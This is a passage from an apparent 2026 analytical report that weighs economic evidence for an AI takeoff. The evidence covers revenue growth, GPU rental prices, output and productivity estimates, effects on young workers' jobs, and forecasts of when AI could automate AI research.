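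You and Bye had offered two interpretations of the growth. It could be a burst that began when coding agents became good enough, around the end of 2025. ChatGPT produced a similar burst in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, but growth slowed to threefold the next year. Or AI could be on its way to automating the whole economy, in which case revenue would keep multiplying long after an ordinary company's growth would have slowed. The autumn figures fit the first interpretation better, but a few months of data are too little to decide between the two, and a chip shortage may be limiting the companies' sales.

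### The price of renting a chip

Todd argues that chip rents could signal a takeoff, because a chip is worth what the AI running on it can earn. If better algorithms let the same chip do more valuable work, companies will pay more to rent it, unless manufacturers add chips fast enough to keep the price down. In spring 2026, an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, cost about $2 an hour to rent. Todd estimated that it could run about ten GPT-5-level AI workers. Todd thought the price of computing might rise towards an American office worker's wage, about $50 an hour, if AI could do that worker's whole job.

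The price of computing normally falls by about 30% a year as chips become more efficient, but in the first months of 2026 it rose by 30%. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described "surge pricing" in the rental market. Todd wondered whether this was a temporary rise caused by the popularity of coding agents or the start of a trend.

The rise in AI chip rents lasted into November. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). On November 17, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, according to *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental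 Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that in one week in late November, the rent of the newer B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour while that of the B300 fell 5.7%.

Price changes look milder in a longer series of posted prices. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* groups chips by age and compares median prices in October 2024 and November 2026.

| Chips | October 2024 | November 2026 |
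|---|---|---|
| Released in 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| Released 2020–2023, including the H100 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The second row is more useful than the first, where the rise partly reflects expensive new models joining the group. The chips in the second row rent for 19% more than they did two years ago. If they had become 30% cheaper each year, they would now rent for about $0.64, but the actual price is two and a half times that.

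Rents rose even though the supply of chips was growing rapidly, so demand must have grown faster still. NVIDIA sold $107.6 billion worth of data center products in its latest quarter, 110% more than a year earlier. Kress also said that the price customers pay per token was still falling. Rents can rise while token prices fall if each chip produces more tokens per hour. For example, if the price of a token halves while a chip produces four times as many per hour, the chip earns twice as much.

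This is roughly the pattern Todd said to look for, but rents would rise in the same way if ordinary businesses were buying more AI. Rents don't show whether AI helped improve the algorithms. They are also far from Todd's endpoint, since $2.74 an hour for ten workers is about 27 cents an hour each.

### Output, productivity and jobs

The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centers has raised US output by only about 0.3%. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual economy with one that had no AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which adds to output in the countries that make it, not in the United States. The estimated gain rises to about 0.6% when it includes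 the effect of the stock market boom, which makes people richer and more willing to spend.

The estimate may be too low. Furman cautions in *What If?* that this model tends to produce small effects, partly because it was fitted to calm periods. But a larger figure wouldn't be evidence of transformation, because Furman's estimate covers only the effect of spending. Building data centers would raise output even if the AI inside them turned out to be useless. Evidence of transformation would have to come from higher productivity, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large".

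A Stanford AI expert quoted in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) is more optimistic. The expert says US productivity growth doubled in 2025 because companies had reached the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. Companies first spend time and money reorganizing around a new technology, which holds down measured productivity, and benefit later. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, disagree about the cause. They think the pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread, and that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all.

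AI's clearest effect on the economy in 2026 is that building it has raised prices. The big AI firms committed about $300 billion to investment in 2025, and Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the New York Fed, finds that the resulting demand has made components more expensive and is now raising the price of consumer electronics. Carollo and colleagues think the effect on prices has been large enough to raise overall inflation.

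The job market has changed for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

AI should have had its largest effect on software by now, and a study of programmers suggests why the economy has changed so little. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). If activity rose by the full 180%, each release now takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. The rest of the job, such as deciding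 what to build, testing it and finding users, hasn't sped up nearly as much.

The same gap may exist inside the laboratories. If research output rose with code at the rate implied by these two figures, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person would produce about 1.7 times as much finished work. That is near the lower end of the range of researcher uplift that the earlier evidence supported. The comparison is rough because a laboratory doesn't have to find users for an experiment.

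### Whether growth should have come first

Growth in the 2026 figures is far below the roughly 19% a year that Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires. Even if we count the foreign factories that make the chips, the extra US spending on data centers is about a third of one percent of world output.

One reading is that the transition hasn't begun, which is correct by the economic criterion. This reading also fits the skeptics' view that AI can speed up many individual tasks without having much effect on the final result.

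The other reading is that AI research is speeding up ahead of the economy. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and may have doubled the pace of progress at one leading laboratory, while economists still argue about whether it has affected productivity. Davidson's model, in which laboratories adopt AI sooner than other employers, fits this better than Christiano's expectation that weaker systems would transform the world before the strongest ones arrived.

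But the economy would also be calm in 2026 if a slow takeoff had begun. AI revenue is around a thousandth of the world economy, by one estimate (You and Bye). If revenue is a rough measure of AI's output and it triples every year, AI adds about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.8 in the third, 5 in the fourth and 15 in the fifth. On that path, growth would not look clearly unusual until about 2029.

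Which reading is right therefore depends mostly on when AI can do all of AI research. If that happens in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, AI will be adding only a few tenths of a percentage point to growth at the time, and the order Christiano predicted will almost certainly be wrong. If it happens around 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation, the economy will have had more than a decade to change first.
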